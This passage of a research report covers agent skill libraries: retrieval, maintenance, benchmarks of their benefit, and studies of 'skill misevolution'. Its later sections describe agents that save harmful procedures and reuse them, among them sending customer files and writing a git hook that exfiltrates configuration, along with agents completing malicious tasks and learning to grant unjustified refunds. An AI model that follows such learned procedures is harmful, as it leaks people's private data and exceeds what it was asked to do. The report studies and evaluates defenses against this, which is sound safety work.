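When a model rewrote the descriptions using the full text, accuracy recovered much of the loss, rising to between 53 and 61 percent. This probably overstates the benefit, because only the correct skills got new descriptions. Still, it suggests that the firm should write the invoice skill's description last, when it knows what the skill does.

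Several things remain unproved at this scale:

- The lead over the larger system is uncertain. With 75 tasks, 6 points amount to four or five tasks. On a second set of 256 machine-written requests, SkillRouter scored 64.1 percent and the larger system 63.7, a difference of one request.
- Finding one useful skill is easier than finding all of them. When a task needed several, SkillRouter's top ten included the full set only 35.3 percent of the time, slightly less often than the larger system's. *SkillsVote* (2026) tested other search methods on pools of 1,000 to 79,141 skills and found that this kind of complete coverage fell for every method as the pool grew.
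- The effect on finished work is small so far. Four coding agents solved 14.9 percent of tasks without skills, 32.7 percent with the correct skills, and 27.6 percent with SkillRouter's first choice. The larger system's first choice gave 25.8 percent, and Zheng and colleagues did not test whether the difference was statistically significant.

A hierarchy divides the search into smaller choices, so the agent first picks a category, such as "customer payments", and then a skill within it. In Xiaoxiao Li's larger libraries, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45 percent to 83–85 percent, and GPT-4o's from about 63 percent to 72 percent. These libraries suited the method because they consisted of neat groups of three similar skills. In a real library, an agent that picks the wrong category will not reach the right skill.

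*SkillLens* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) divides each skill into a hierarchy of policies, strategies, procedures and single actions, so that an agent can reuse parts of it. A model decides whether to accept a part, break it down further, rewrite it or skip it. This raised an agent's success rate on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, from 45.00 to 51.31 percent. With this system, an agent writing to suppliers could reuse the invoice skill's address lookup and leave out its demand for payment.

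A dependency graph links each skill to the skills it needs. A text search for payment reminders may miss `read-ledger` because the request doesn't mention a ledger. A graph search finds the invoice skill and follows its link to `read-ledger`. According to Yubo Li's survey, a system called Graph of Skills used this method on libraries of 200 to 2,000 skills, and kept agents' performance up while using fewer tokens. But somebody has to keep the links correct, since a wrong link will load the wrong skill every time the search follows it.

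### Refining, merging, splitting and pruning

Search can only work with what the library contains, so the firm also has to maintain it. Four operations do most of the work:

- **Refine** changes a skill's content but not the way other software calls it. The firm might add a step that subtracts credit notes.
- **Merge** combines skills that overlap. If two agents each learned to send reminders, the firm can keep the better parts of both. The merged skill shouldn't automatically inherit the permissions of both.
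- **Split** divides a skill that does separate jobs. Address lookup could become its own skill, which the firm's newsletter could also use.
- **Prune** removes a skill from use. Quarantine, a reversible hold, is safer than deletion because the firm may later find that it needed the skill.

The most direct evidence for merging and pruning comes from *AutoRefine* (Qiu, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Yubo Li's survey describes a version of the system that periodically merged and pruned its skill library while learning to plan trips. Without this maintenance, the pass rate fell from 35.6 to 31.1 percent, the library grew to 4.5 times the size, and the rate at which the agent used its skills dropped from 0.71 to 0.08. If that rate is the share of stored skills in use, growth alone would have reduced it only to about 0.16. The rest of the drop would mean that the agent used about half as many skills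 as it did with maintenance, so the clutter was keeping it from using useful ones. The experiment removed merging and pruning together, so it is unclear which mattered more. The current version of *AutoRefine* uses a different method that includes neither operation.

Song, Pu and Zhao (2026), in *SkillOps*, treat the accumulated faults of a library as a form of technical debt, the software term for shortcuts that cause work later. They describe each skill as a contract (P, O, A, V, F): what must be true before it runs, the operation, what it produces, a check on the product, and its known ways of failing. SkillOps uses contracts and logs to give every skill five scores between 0 and 1:

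- U, utility: how often recent tasks used the skill successfully.
- R, redundancy: how many near-duplicates it has.
- C, compatibility: how many of its links connect skills whose outputs and inputs match.
- F, failure risk: how often it fails.
- G, validation gap: 1 if nothing checks its output, otherwise 0.

With equal weights that add up to 1, the health of a library of N skills is:

H = (1/N) × Σ [U + (1 − R) + C + (1 − F) + (1 − G)] / 5

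An average like this can hide a serious fault. If one skill in a library of 200 goes from always succeeding to always failing, U falls by 1 and F rises by 1, but H drops by only 0.002. The firm should look at each skill's scores as well as H. SkillOps also passes risk along dependency links, so if `read-ledger` becomes unreliable, the invoice skill's risk rises before any reminder goes wrong.

SkillOps then merges, repairs or retires skills and adds missing checks, using fixed rules that need almost no calls to a model. On ALFWorld, an agent built around SkillOps succeeded on 79.5 percent of tasks, 8.8 points more than the best alternative. Without the maintenance, it succeeded on 71.9 percent, according to Yubo Li's survey. When Song and colleagues gave the maintained library to other agents that relied on search, the gain was only 0.68 to 2.90 points. That smaller gain is a better guide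 for a firm that wants to keep its present agent. In both cases, a plan counted as correct only if it matched the reference sequence exactly. For the larger libraries, Song and colleagues also added artificial faults that SkillOps was designed to fix, such as duplicates and missing checks.

ContractSkill applies a similar idea to a single skill. It turns a loosely written web skill into a contract with conditions that a program can check before and after the skill runs. A failed check shows roughly where the fault is, and the system repairs only that part, which is easier for a person to review than a full rewrite. Yubo Li's survey reports that on VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks that involve images, the repaired skills beat unrepaired skills that an agent had written for itself.

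### Signs of a decaying library

| Sign | How the firm can detect it | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | Two skills have similar descriptions, inputs and outputs | Merge them and run the tests of both |
| Stale dependencies | A column, program or service no longer matches the record | Refine the skill and retest it |
| Skills never loaded | The usage log has no recent entry | Check whether the agent can find the skill |
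| Repairs that break working skills | The new version fails a case that the old one passed | Restore the old version |

A skill that no agent loads may still be useful. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the agents ignored skills known to be relevant. Before pruning a skill, the firm should run a task that calls for it and see whether the agent opens it. Some skills are also rarely needed. SkillOps would give a low utility score to a skill that prepares the annual accounts, even though the firm would need it every January.

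Bad repairs often start with a wrong diagnosis. If the agent skips the step that subtracts payments, it may have failed to follow sound instructions, and rewriting the step could make the skill worse. Yubo Li's survey describes EmbodiSkill, a system that tries to separate faults in the skill from the agent's failures to follow it before changing anything. The firm can do something similar by running the unchanged skill several more times on the ledger that caused the failure.

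### Earlier versions and fresh tests

Even a careful repair can break something else, so every change should create a new version and leave the old one in storage. The new version then has to pass an admission test of its own. The current version of *AutoRefine* uses two sets of cases for this. The correction set, K, contains failures that the change should fix, and the preservation set, P, contains cases that already work. If old(x) and new(x) are the scores of the two versions on case x, the new version gets in only if:

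Σ over K of [new(x) − old(x)] > 0, and new(x) ≥ old(x) for every x in P

For the credit-note change, K would contain ledgers on which the old skill asked for too much, while P would contain ledgers with part-payments, disputes and missing addresses that the old skill handled correctly. The new version also has to pass the cases kept from earlier changes, so the test grows with each change. When Qiu and colleagues removed this check, their system's success rate fell by 16.11 percentage points.

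The rule against any regression can reject a good change by chance. Suppose P has 20 cases, the old version passed them all, and the new version is just as good but fails any given case 5 percent of the time by chance. The new version will pass all 20 only 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). As in the first admission test, repeating the cases and reading the failed runs helps distinguish chance failures from real regressions.

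A skill can also need retesting when nobody has edited it. The content hash covers only the skill's files, so it won't detect a change in the ledger's columns or in how a new model follows the instructions. The firm should rerun the admission test whenever a listed dependency, the model or the harness changes.

The same applies to restoring an earlier version of a skill. Suppose the firm renamed the ledger's "paid" column in July and updated the skill to match. If it restores the June version in September, the skill will look for a column name that no longer exists. The firm should therefore test the earlier version against the current ledger before an agent uses it again.

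## Measuring whether a skill library helps

An admission test checks only one skill at a time, so the firm's library of a dozen skills may be a poor investment even if every skill has passed. One skill can distract the agent from another, a newer model may not need the skills, and someone has to pay to write and maintain them. To find out whether the investment is worthwhile, the firm has to compare the same agent with and without the whole library.

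### A fair comparison

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without skills written by people. Each agent did 87 tasks, such as estimating flood risk or repairing software, three times with the skills and three times without, and a program checked the results. The study tested 18 combinations of model and harness, for a total of 9,396 runs.

The harness has to stay the same because it can matter nearly as much as the skills. With the same skills, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 61.2 percent of the tasks in Claude Code and 53.1 percent in another harness, OpenHands. The system in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) raised the score of a small model, GPT-OSS-20B, by 15.4 points, of which 5.2 came from the harness and 10.2 from what the agent learned.

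The test tasks must also be new to the agent, because a skill library can help on the tasks the agent practised and hurt on others. *SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) let agents write skills while practising, then froze the library. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 9 more of the 90 practice tasks with its finished library than without one, but 5 fewer of 90 new tasks.

To compare two learning methods fairly, both need the same amount of practice. *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) gave every method the same agent, the same task split, and the same number of runs and rounds of revision. Comparisons of scores from different papers rarely meet this standard, even when the benchmark has the same name. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) found that the current 87 tasks in SkillsBench include only 79 of the 86 that an earlier paper used, and that some of those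 79 have changed.

Finally, someone has to count the costs. In Claude Code, skills raised the average cost of a run with Opus 4.7 from $5.21 to $6.74. More runs succeeded, though, so the cost per success fell from about $12.10 to $11.00. For Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands, it rose from about $2.50 to $3.60. These figures leave out the cost of writing the skills. If F is that cost, n the number of runs over which the skills will be used, c the cost of a run and p the success rate, then:

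cost per success = (c + F/n) / p

With Opus 4.7, a skill saves money only if the cost of writing it, spread over the number of runs (F/n), is below about 68 cents. A skill that cost $68 to write would need about 100 runs to break even.

### Loading, following and helping

The invoice agent may send a correct set of reminders without any help from the skill. The firm should check separately whether the agent opened the skill, whether it followed the important steps, such as subtracting earlier payments, and whether the results were better than without the skill.

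How often an agent opens saved skills is easy to measure but is weak evidence that the skills help. In *SkillFlow*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents build their own libraries while working through 166 office tasks. GPT 5.3 Codex opened a saved skill on 85 percent of the tasks, but its completion rate was 6.0 points lower than without skills. Claude Opus 4.6 opened one on 46 percent of the tasks, and its completion rate was 8.4 points higher than without skills.

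A skill can't help if the agent ignores it. In SkillsBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened a relevant skill in 54 percent of its OpenHands runs and passed 69 percent of those. It passed about 34 percent of the others, which is also its score without any skills. The agent may have opened skills mainly on easier tasks, so this doesn't prove that opening them caused the difference.

Whether an agent follows a skill is harder to judge. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a model to compare each run with a successful one and score the similarity out of 100. Agents with human-written skills scored 84, and agents with machine-written skills scored about 75. But agents with no skill scored 70, so most of the similarity came from what the agents would have done without a skill.

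An agent can also follow a skill too closely. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that required four files in the `ci/` folder. Without a skill, the agent passed all 16 checks. With a relevant skill, it copied a template that named a different folder, put the files there and failed 14 checks.

A test of a skill library should let the agent choose which skills to open, as in an admission test, because forcing it to load them overstates how much the library will help. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested the same human-written skills under increasingly realistic conditions. Agents first had to load the skills, then could choose whether to load them, and then had to pick them out from irrelevant ones. Performance dropped substantially as the conditions became more realistic.

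### Skills written by people

In SkillsBench, human-written skills raised the average pass rate by 16.6 points, from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. The benefit was largest in natural science (28.8 points) and much smaller in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7), where models already know more of the usual methods. In the flood-risk task, for example, agents without the skill improvised their statistics and almost always failed. The skill specified the distribution that US government hydrologists use and the functions for fitting it, and the pass rate rose from 1.9 to 68.5 percent.

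Han and colleagues found almost no benefit from 98 public software skills. They wrote ten tasks for each skill and ran every task with and without it in four combinations of model and harness. The average share of checks passed rose from 76.6 to 76.9 percent. Four skills helped significantly, two did harm, and 92 had no detectable effect. The harness loaded each skill at the start, so the agents can't have overlooked them.

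Some of those six significant results may be due to chance, because 98 useless skills would produce up to about five at the 5 percent threshold. Two are hard to attribute to chance because their effects were large and went the same way in all four combinations. A skill for the configuration library Viper raised the score by 17.7 points, and one for asynchronous Python lowered it by 17.0. The Viper result is partly circular, though, because the researchers derived the tasks from the skill and expected agents to use Viper to complete them. Skills with no detectable effect may still have one, because ten tasks per skill can reveal only large or very consistent differences.

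The gap between the two benchmarks mostly reflects how the researchers chose tasks and skills. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and used skills from the top quarter for quality. These averaged 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. Han and colleagues chose skills by subject and by how practical they were to test. SkillsBench therefore shows what good skills can do for tasks that need them, while SWE-Skills-Bench is a better guide to what happens when a developer installs a plausible skill from a public site.

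Incomplete skills can be worse than having no skills. Lei and colleagues gave agents human-written skills that covered the basic procedure but deliberately left gaps. When the agents couldn't revise the skills, success on new tasks fell by 2.4 points on average, and seven of the ten models did worse.

### Skills that agents write for themselves

Results for skills that agents write themselves look contradictory. The table compares agents that used such skills with the same agents without skills. One of the studies included, *SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026), gave agents repetitive tasks, such as analysing five code repositories in the same way, and let them save working sequences of steps as code.

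| Benchmark | When the agent writes the skill | Feedback | Tested on | Change in success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | Before attempting the task | None | The same task | −11.5 to −8.1 |
| SkillLearnBench | From one example of a task | None, its own review or a teacher's hints | Several versions of that task | +17 to +21 on average |
| SkillFlow | After each task | A list of what was wrong or missing | The next task of the same type | −6.0 to +8.4 |
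| SkillEvolBench | During three practice tasks | Test results and diagnoses | Harder, related tasks | −6.7 to +1.1 |
| SkillCraft | During a task, after a success | Whether the code runs and returns usable data | Repeated steps and similar tasks | +0.8 to +13.5 |

SkillsBench instructs the agent to write a skill without solving the task, and a fresh session then uses that skill, so the benchmark doesn't test learning from practice. The result is evidence against skills that a model writes from general knowledge, which also did badly in the OpenSkill experiment. Jiang and colleagues report that the average loss was only 1.3 points in an early 2026 version of the benchmark. The later figures come from different models and a partly different set of tasks, so they don't show that models are getting worse at writing skills.

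Li and colleagues examined twelve of these runs to find out what went wrong. In ten of them, the agent never mentioned the skills, so their content can't have caused the result. In other cases the content clearly did matter. One skill for calculating the mass of a scanned object specified that the measurements were in millimetres, and the agent's answer was wrong by a factor of a thousand, though the benchmark later began accepting that reading of the data as well. The clearest success came from a skill that leaked the answer by listing the exact page elements the verifier would check.

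A skill's measured benefit also depends on how often agents succeed without it. SkillLearnBench includes only tasks that agents usually failed without a skill, and in its main test their success rate without one was 10.2 percent. A bad skill could therefore lower the score by about 10 points at most, while a good one could raise it much more. In SkillsBench, the agents that wrote their own skills already passed 36 to 47 percent of tasks without them, so their scores could fall much further. This probably explains why skills that agents wrote without any practice raised the score to 30.4 percent in SkillLearnBench but lowered it in SkillsBench. Human-written skills reached 74.5 percent in SkillLearnBench, far above the agent-written ones.

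Skills also help more when the next task resembles the last. SkillFlow groups its tasks into families that share an underlying workflow. SkillEvolBench tests whether the agent notices that it needs a skill inside a larger request, resists a tempting shortcut and combines several skills. On these harder tasks, agents averaged 34.7 percent without skills and 32.1 percent with skills they had written and revised after failures.

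Agents in the same benchmark did better, at 37.6 percent, when they could read condensed records of their earlier attempts. This suggests that writing the skills discarded useful details. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Opus 4.6 scored higher with skills (71.1 percent) than with its past history (51.0 percent), but they put the full history in front of each task, whereas Lei and colleagues retrieved short summaries of related attempts. Any claim that a skill library helps should show that it outperforms a well-organised record of past runs, which takes little work to produce.

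Feedback from outside the agent probably helps, as the surrogate verifier did in the CoEvoSkills experiment, but the evidence in SkillLearnBench is mixed. On office tasks, skills improved over four rounds with a teacher's hints and got worse when the agent only reviewed its own work. But across all tasks and models, shorter versions of the two methods scored 27.5 percent with the teacher and 31.1 percent without. The agents ignored more of the skills they had written with the teacher's help than of those they had written without it.

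### Who writes and who uses a skill

A skill may help the model that wrote it more than it helps other models, and *SkillGen*'s results showed that using another model's skill can do harm. Chen and colleagues tested such transfers by having four models write skills for eight difficult tasks, then giving each set to all four. With Claude's skills, every model solved all eight tasks and used 54 to 81 percent fewer tokens. With MiniMax's skills, the change in token use ranged from an 18 percent decrease to a 48 percent increase. Gemini's skills reduced Claude's token use by 69 percent and Gemini's own by 15 percent, so the savings depend on both the model that writes the skills and the model that uses them. Eight tasks are too few to rank the models reliably.

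Zhong and colleagues had six models write skills for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to use. Averaged over the four writing methods, its success rate was 27 percent with skills from the smallest Claude model and 22 percent with skills from the smallest Gemini model. With skills from the middle and largest models in either family, it was about 31 or 32 percent. A firm may therefore need a competent model to write its skills, but not necessarily the most expensive one.

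*From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) studied whether skills help across five subject areas, with several models writing and using them. It examined gaining experience, extracting a skill and using it as separate stages, so that a failure at one would not be mistaken for a failure at another. The researchers turned their findings into general instructions for the model that writes skills, and these improved extraction in every combination they tested.

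### Stronger and weaker models

According to Yubo Li's survey, one pattern in the literature is that weaker models gain more from skills. This is plausible because a skill can supply knowledge that a weak model lacks. In SkillsBench, MiniMax M2.7 with skills (34.9 percent) slightly outperformed the stronger GLM 5.1 without them (32.7 percent).

Starting score and gain are almost uncorrelated (−0.03) across the benchmark's 18 combinations. Still, a model has to be good enough to use the skills. The weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained least. It opened a relevant skill in fewer than half its runs, and usually failed even when it did.

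The answer also depends on how one measures the gain. Li and colleagues report the share of the remaining failures that skills remove:

g = (with − without) / (1 − without)

Which model benefits more from skills can depend on the measure. MiniMax M2.7 gained 16.8 points and GPT-5.5 in OpenHands gained 15.8, but GPT-5.5 started at 51.5 percent, so its gain removed 33 percent of its failures, compared with 21 percent for MiniMax. In SkillCraft, GLM-4.7's success rate rose from 72 to 86 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had little room to improve on its initial 94 percent. But skills cut Claude's token use by 71 percent and GLM's by 39 percent.

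When agents write their own skills, using a stronger model seems to help but doesn't guarantee a larger gain. In SkillFlow, the largest gain went to Opus 4.6, which was already the best model, and the next largest to MiniMax M2.5, one of the weakest. For four of the eleven models, the score changed by only one task. Zhao and colleagues concluded from the agents' logs that almost any model can write a skill, and that models differ more in whether they can recognise and repair a bad one.

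None of the studies discussed here tested the strongest public models of December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The newest models in the six main benchmarks are Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and *SWE-Skills-Bench* used smaller or cheaper models. In October 2026, Huang and colleagues showed that the newer Claude Haiku 5.5 could improve its own skills for simulated banking tasks.

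Some skills will become unnecessary as models improve. Han and colleagues found that a skill for a JavaScript testing tool raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by 41 points, largely because it led the agent to install the tool and run the tests. In the other three combinations tested, the agent nearly always did both without the skill, so the skill gave no consistent benefit. A skill that records a firm's own rules, such as which customers' disputes a person must handle, should stay useful for longer because no model can learn those rules in advance.

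### Small and large libraries

The case for small libraries rests partly on SkillsBench. Scores rose by 18.0 points on tasks that came with one skill, 19.0 on those with two or three, and 10.1 on those with four or more. They rose by about 20 points on tasks with short or medium-length instructions, but by only 0.7 on those with the longest. However, each group contained different tasks, and only five tasks had the longest instructions. Harder or more varied tasks may have needed more skills, which could explain their smaller gains.

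SkillFlow gives similar but imperfect support for compact libraries. Opus 4.6 ended with about one skill per family of tasks, while two Qwen models that gained nothing ended with more than five. But GPT 5.3 Codex also kept about one per family and had the largest loss. A compact library can still contain a bad skill, which the agent will then use repeatedly.

Lei and colleagues tested this more directly by requiring agents to add a script, reference file or other resource whenever they updated a skill. With these larger self-written libraries, the success rate on new tasks was on average 1.1 percentage points lower than without skills. Results varied widely. Gemini 3 Flash's success rate fell from 35.6 to 27.8 percent, while Opus 4.6's rose from 37.8 to 40.0 percent. Extra files helped when they contained something reusable, such as a checking script, and hurt when they preserved details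 of one old task.

Breaking skills into small parts that call one another is also risky. When Chen and colleagues allowed this, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 90 to 79 percent. In one case, a basic skill returned an empty field for a rare dog breed, and every skill that depended on it failed. This risk and the search problems in large libraries are good reasons to add skills slowly, but none of these studies establishes an ideal number of skills.

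### Judging a system

Someone deciding whether to adopt or keep a skill library can use this procedure:

1. Choose tasks from the work that the library is meant for, following the same rules as for an admission test.
2. Run each task with the library, with an empty library, and with short summaries of past runs. Keep the model, harness, instructions and time limits the same, and reset the sandbox each time.
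3. Let the agent choose which skills to open, and repeat every run at least three times.
4. Record loading, following and results separately for each run.
5. Work out the cost per success, including practice, writing, testing and maintenance.
6. Compare the results task by task with a sign test, and read the runs that the library broke.
7. Repeat the comparison when the model or harness changes, and quarantine skills that no longer help.

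## Unsafe procedures that agents teach themselves

An agent can learn harmful procedures from the same skill library that makes it more successful. Suppose the firm has its agent practise answering disputes in the sandbox. A simulated customer, Bexley Print, refuses to pay an invoice. The agent replies with Bexley's whole customer file attached, and Bexley pays because the file shows that the sum is right. The file also contains a credit report and the staff's private notes, but the verifier checks only whether the dispute ended, so it passes the run. The agent then adds a line to its invoice skill: "Attach the customer file to prevent disputes." Resetting the sandbox deletes the email but leaves this line in the skill. Months later, somebody asks the agent to send the usual payment reminders, and it sends each overdue customer's file to whatever address the contacts sheet gives.

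Mao and colleagues call this failure skill misevolution. The agent writes an unsafe procedure into a skill, retrieves that skill during a later task, and follows it. Interrupting any of these three steps prevents the harm. A reviewer might delete the line about customer files, the agent might not load the skill, or it might load the skill but decline to attach anything.

The unsafe step stays in the skill because it worked. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that systems that choose which memories to keep by how well the task went will favour successful runs, whether or not they were safe. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, argue that success in one case is evidence that a step is useful, but not permission to use it more widely. If Bexley had asked for its own payment history, sending it would probably have been fine, but the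 skill turns one reply to one customer into a rule for all customers.

### 525 tasks with only the library carried over

In August 2026, Mao and colleagues published *Practice Makes Unsafe*, which tests whether this happens to real agents. They wrote 525 tasks and divided them into 25 episodes. Each episode has seven blocks of three tasks:

- Blocks 1, 3 and 5 contain nine malicious tasks, which ask for something harmful in the course of ordinary-looking work.
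- Blocks 2, 4 and 6 contain nine harmless tasks of a similar kind.
- Block 7, the "new session", contains three more harmless tasks and shows what the agent has carried over.

The agent updates its skill library after each of the first six blocks, and only the library carries over from one task to the next. Before the last block, the test environment exports the skills as SKILL.md files and starts a fresh agent that can read nothing else from the earlier tasks. The researchers had checked that an agent without skills completed the harmless tasks safely, so any new harm should come from the library.

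If L₀ is the starting library and L₇ the final one, an episode shows skill misevolution when:

1. L₇ contains at least one unsafe skill;
2. the agent retrieves an unsafe skill on some new-session task q; and
3. Harm(q, L₇) > Harm(q, L₀), where Harm is 1 if the agent completes a harmful objective and 0 if it does not.

The third condition excludes harm that the agent would have done anyway.

The study tested four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw), each with five methods of learning skills, plus a method built into Hermes, for a total of 21 combinations. The agents wrote unsafe skills in all 21 combinations, retrieved one in the new session in 19, and caused harm there in 15. When a second model, Grok 4.5, judged the results, it counted harm in 14.

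One episode involved Git hooks, which are scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically at certain moments. In a malicious task, Claude Code was asked to write a hook that would send local configuration files to a "team" address, and to save this as the standard convention. The agent complied both with and without skill learning. In the new session, it was asked only for the standard hooks for a fresh copy of a project. Without learned skills, the agent wrote a hook that copied templates locally. With them, it loaded the saved skill and wrote a hook that sent the configuration files to an outside address. It finished the requested work in both cases, so the two runs would have scored the same on a test of usefulness.

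Skill learning made agents better at the harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations and more likely to complete the malicious tasks in 17. The agent caused harm in the new session in 15 combinations, and in 12 of those it also finished more of its harmless work there than it did without learning.

In an experiment with two of the combinations, harm in the new session rose from 16.0 percent of tasks before any malicious tasks to 35.3 percent after three and 41.3 percent after nine. Mixing harmless tasks into the same library updates made little difference.

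### Why the rates do not describe ordinary use

All 21 combinations used the same underlying model, MiniMax-M2.7. Another model might refuse more of the malicious tasks, or skip an unsafe step when it reads one.

The researchers also designed the tasks to produce the failure. Nine of the 21 tasks in each episode were malicious, built around patterns that an automated attacker had already found to work. For three of the learning methods, the test environment also counted a completed malicious task as a success. EvoSkill learned only from failures, so when the agent refused a malicious task, EvoSkill treated the refusal as a fault to correct. It would have learned very different lessons from a verifier that rejected harmful runs. In the new session, EvoSkill caused harm on all four agents, at rates of 25.3 to 30.7 percent.

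When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious learning tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1 to 1.5 percent. This is good evidence that the malicious tasks caused most of the harm. Neither figure is an estimate for ordinary use, because real work falls between the two conditions. The customer file came from an ordinary task with a tempting shortcut, which neither condition was designed to test.

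The individual rates are noisy too. Each combination had 75 new-session tasks, and one harmful task was enough to count it among the 15. OpenClaw with the SkillClaw method caused harm on one task in 75, no more than it did without skill learning. Claude Code with the AutoSkill method caused harm on 16.0 percent of tasks in the main experiment and 34.7 percent in the experiment on the amount of malicious work, although the schedule was the same. The study shows convincingly that harm can pass through a skill library, but it doesn't establish how often a firm should expect this to happen.

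### Bad habits without malicious tasks

Earlier work found that agents can pick up harmful habits even when nobody asks for anything harmful. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) introduced the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to undesirable results. They studied changes to model weights, memory, tools and workflows.

The tool experiment had 25 cases, each based on a different type of software vulnerability. An agent first did a harmless task and could save a tool for it, such as a program that unpacks an archive. It then got a similar task where carelessness could cause harm. For example, the second archive might contain a file path designed to overwrite something outside the chosen folder. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the second run was safe.

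The eight models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen2.5-72B. Depending on the model, 56 to 76 percent of runs were unsafe, and the average was 65.5 percent. (The paper's introduction gives "over 76%", which doesn't match its own results.) In slightly more than half of the unsafe runs, the saved tool was itself vulnerable. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check, so inspecting the tool at the time it was saved would not have helped.

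In one memory experiment, a simulated customer-service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B handled 100 rounds of requests and remembered the ratings it received. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then abruptly became unsafe. The researchers found in the logs that the agent had recently received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund, and had then treated refunds as the way to earn good ratings. This is a single simulation, but it shows how an agent can start repeating a mistake after being rewarded for it once.

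Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in which an agent's past records favoured a shortcut of this kind. Seven models gave unsafe answers 71.8 percent of the time on average with these records, and never without them. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules reduced the rate to 51.4 percent.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) reported similar experiments on 11 newer models. The two papers share several authors, so this isn't an independent replication. The memory test again had 40 cases, covering sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any condition. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the other ten models.

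| Unsafe answers (ten models) | Without past records | With past records | With records and a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 40–80% | 70–100% | 0–100% |
| Customer service | 0–10% | 90–100% | 70–100% |
| Medicine | 0% | 50–100% | 30–80% |
| Finance | 0–10% | 0–60% | 0–60% |

The records had the clearest effect in customer service, where almost all the unsafe behaviour appeared only when models had them. In sales, most models already behaved unsafely in many cases without the records, so the records account for only part of the final rate. The reminder reduced GPT-5.2's rate in sales from 100 percent to zero but left it at 100 percent in customer service, and two models behaved unsafely more often in sales with the reminder than without it.

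The tool test used 25 cases, and the share of unsafe reuse ranged from 24 percent for GPT-5.2 to 56 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40 percent, so a model that resists bad lessons from memory can still reuse an unsafe tool. Liu and colleagues report that every model scored zero before it could save tools. This baseline is not very informative, because their measure counts a run only if the agent reuses a saved tool. An agent that writes equally vulnerable code from scratch would also score zero. A safety reminder cut Gemini 3 Pro's rate to 16 percent but raised Kimi K2's from 40 to 52 percent, an increase of three runs out of 25.

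The large differences between models are another reason not to generalise from Mao and colleagues' results, which come from a single model. They also suggest that a general instruction to be careful is not enough to protect a library that many agents share.

### How SafeEvolve works

Mao and colleagues propose a remedy called SafeEvolve, which adds checks to an existing learning method. The checks run when the agent writes a skill and again when a later task might use it. (A separate paper, *SafeEvolve* (2026), describes a different system with the same name.)

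1. The learning method proposes a new or revised skill.
2. A model called the critic reads the skill and its history. It gives the skill a risk score, ρ, between 0 and 1, and marks any unsafe passages.
3. Another model, the deleter, removes those passages or narrows a rule that is too general. It may not add anything.
4. The critic scores the edited version. SafeEvolve accepts the edit only if the skill still loads and its risk is lower. After two unsuccessful attempts, the original enters the library with the critic's findings attached.
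5. When a task needs a skill, SafeEvolve ranks the candidates by u − ρ, where u is the skill's estimated usefulness.
6. If the task ends in harm, every skill that the agent retrieved for it gets a mark. SafeEvolve retires a skill after two marks, or if its risk reaches 0.6. It also retires skills that prove to be of little use.

Suppose two skills could handle a dispute. The first attaches the customer file and has a usefulness of 0.9 and a risk of 0.5. The second sends only the disputed invoice and has a usefulness of 0.7 and a risk of 0.1. Subtracting risk from usefulness gives the first skill 0.4 and the second 0.6, so the second ranks higher even though the first settles more disputes.

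Mao and colleagues tested SafeEvolve only on OpenClaw, with AutoSkill and EvoSkill as the learning methods. The table averages the results for the two methods and covers 150 new-session tasks for each form of protection. SecureClaw and ClawKeeper are existing security systems for OpenClaw. The "usefulness only" version could retire skills that did not help with harmless work, but received no safety information. SafeEvolve-UP is a variant designed to keep more of the useful steps.

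| Protection | Retrieved an unsafe skill | Caused harm | Finished the harmless task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Usefulness only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| ClawKeeper | 25.3% | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve cut unsafe retrieval by three-quarters and harm by about four-fifths, but the agent's completion rate on harmless tasks also fell by 12.7 percentage points. The abstract's claim that SafeEvolve keeps usefulness within 0.4 points covers the learning tasks, not the new session.

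SecureClaw compares well with SafeEvolve. It allowed harm on seven tasks, one more than SafeEvolve, but agents using it finished 29 more harmless tasks. SafeEvolve's clearest advantage is that agents retrieved far fewer unsafe skills, which should matter more with a model that follows its skills more closely. The "usefulness only" version prevented more than half of the harm without any information about safety, so ordinary maintenance may account for much of the reduction. The benefit depended on the learning method, however. This version eliminated harm with EvoSkill but slightly increased it with AutoSkill, from 14.7 to 16.0 percent.

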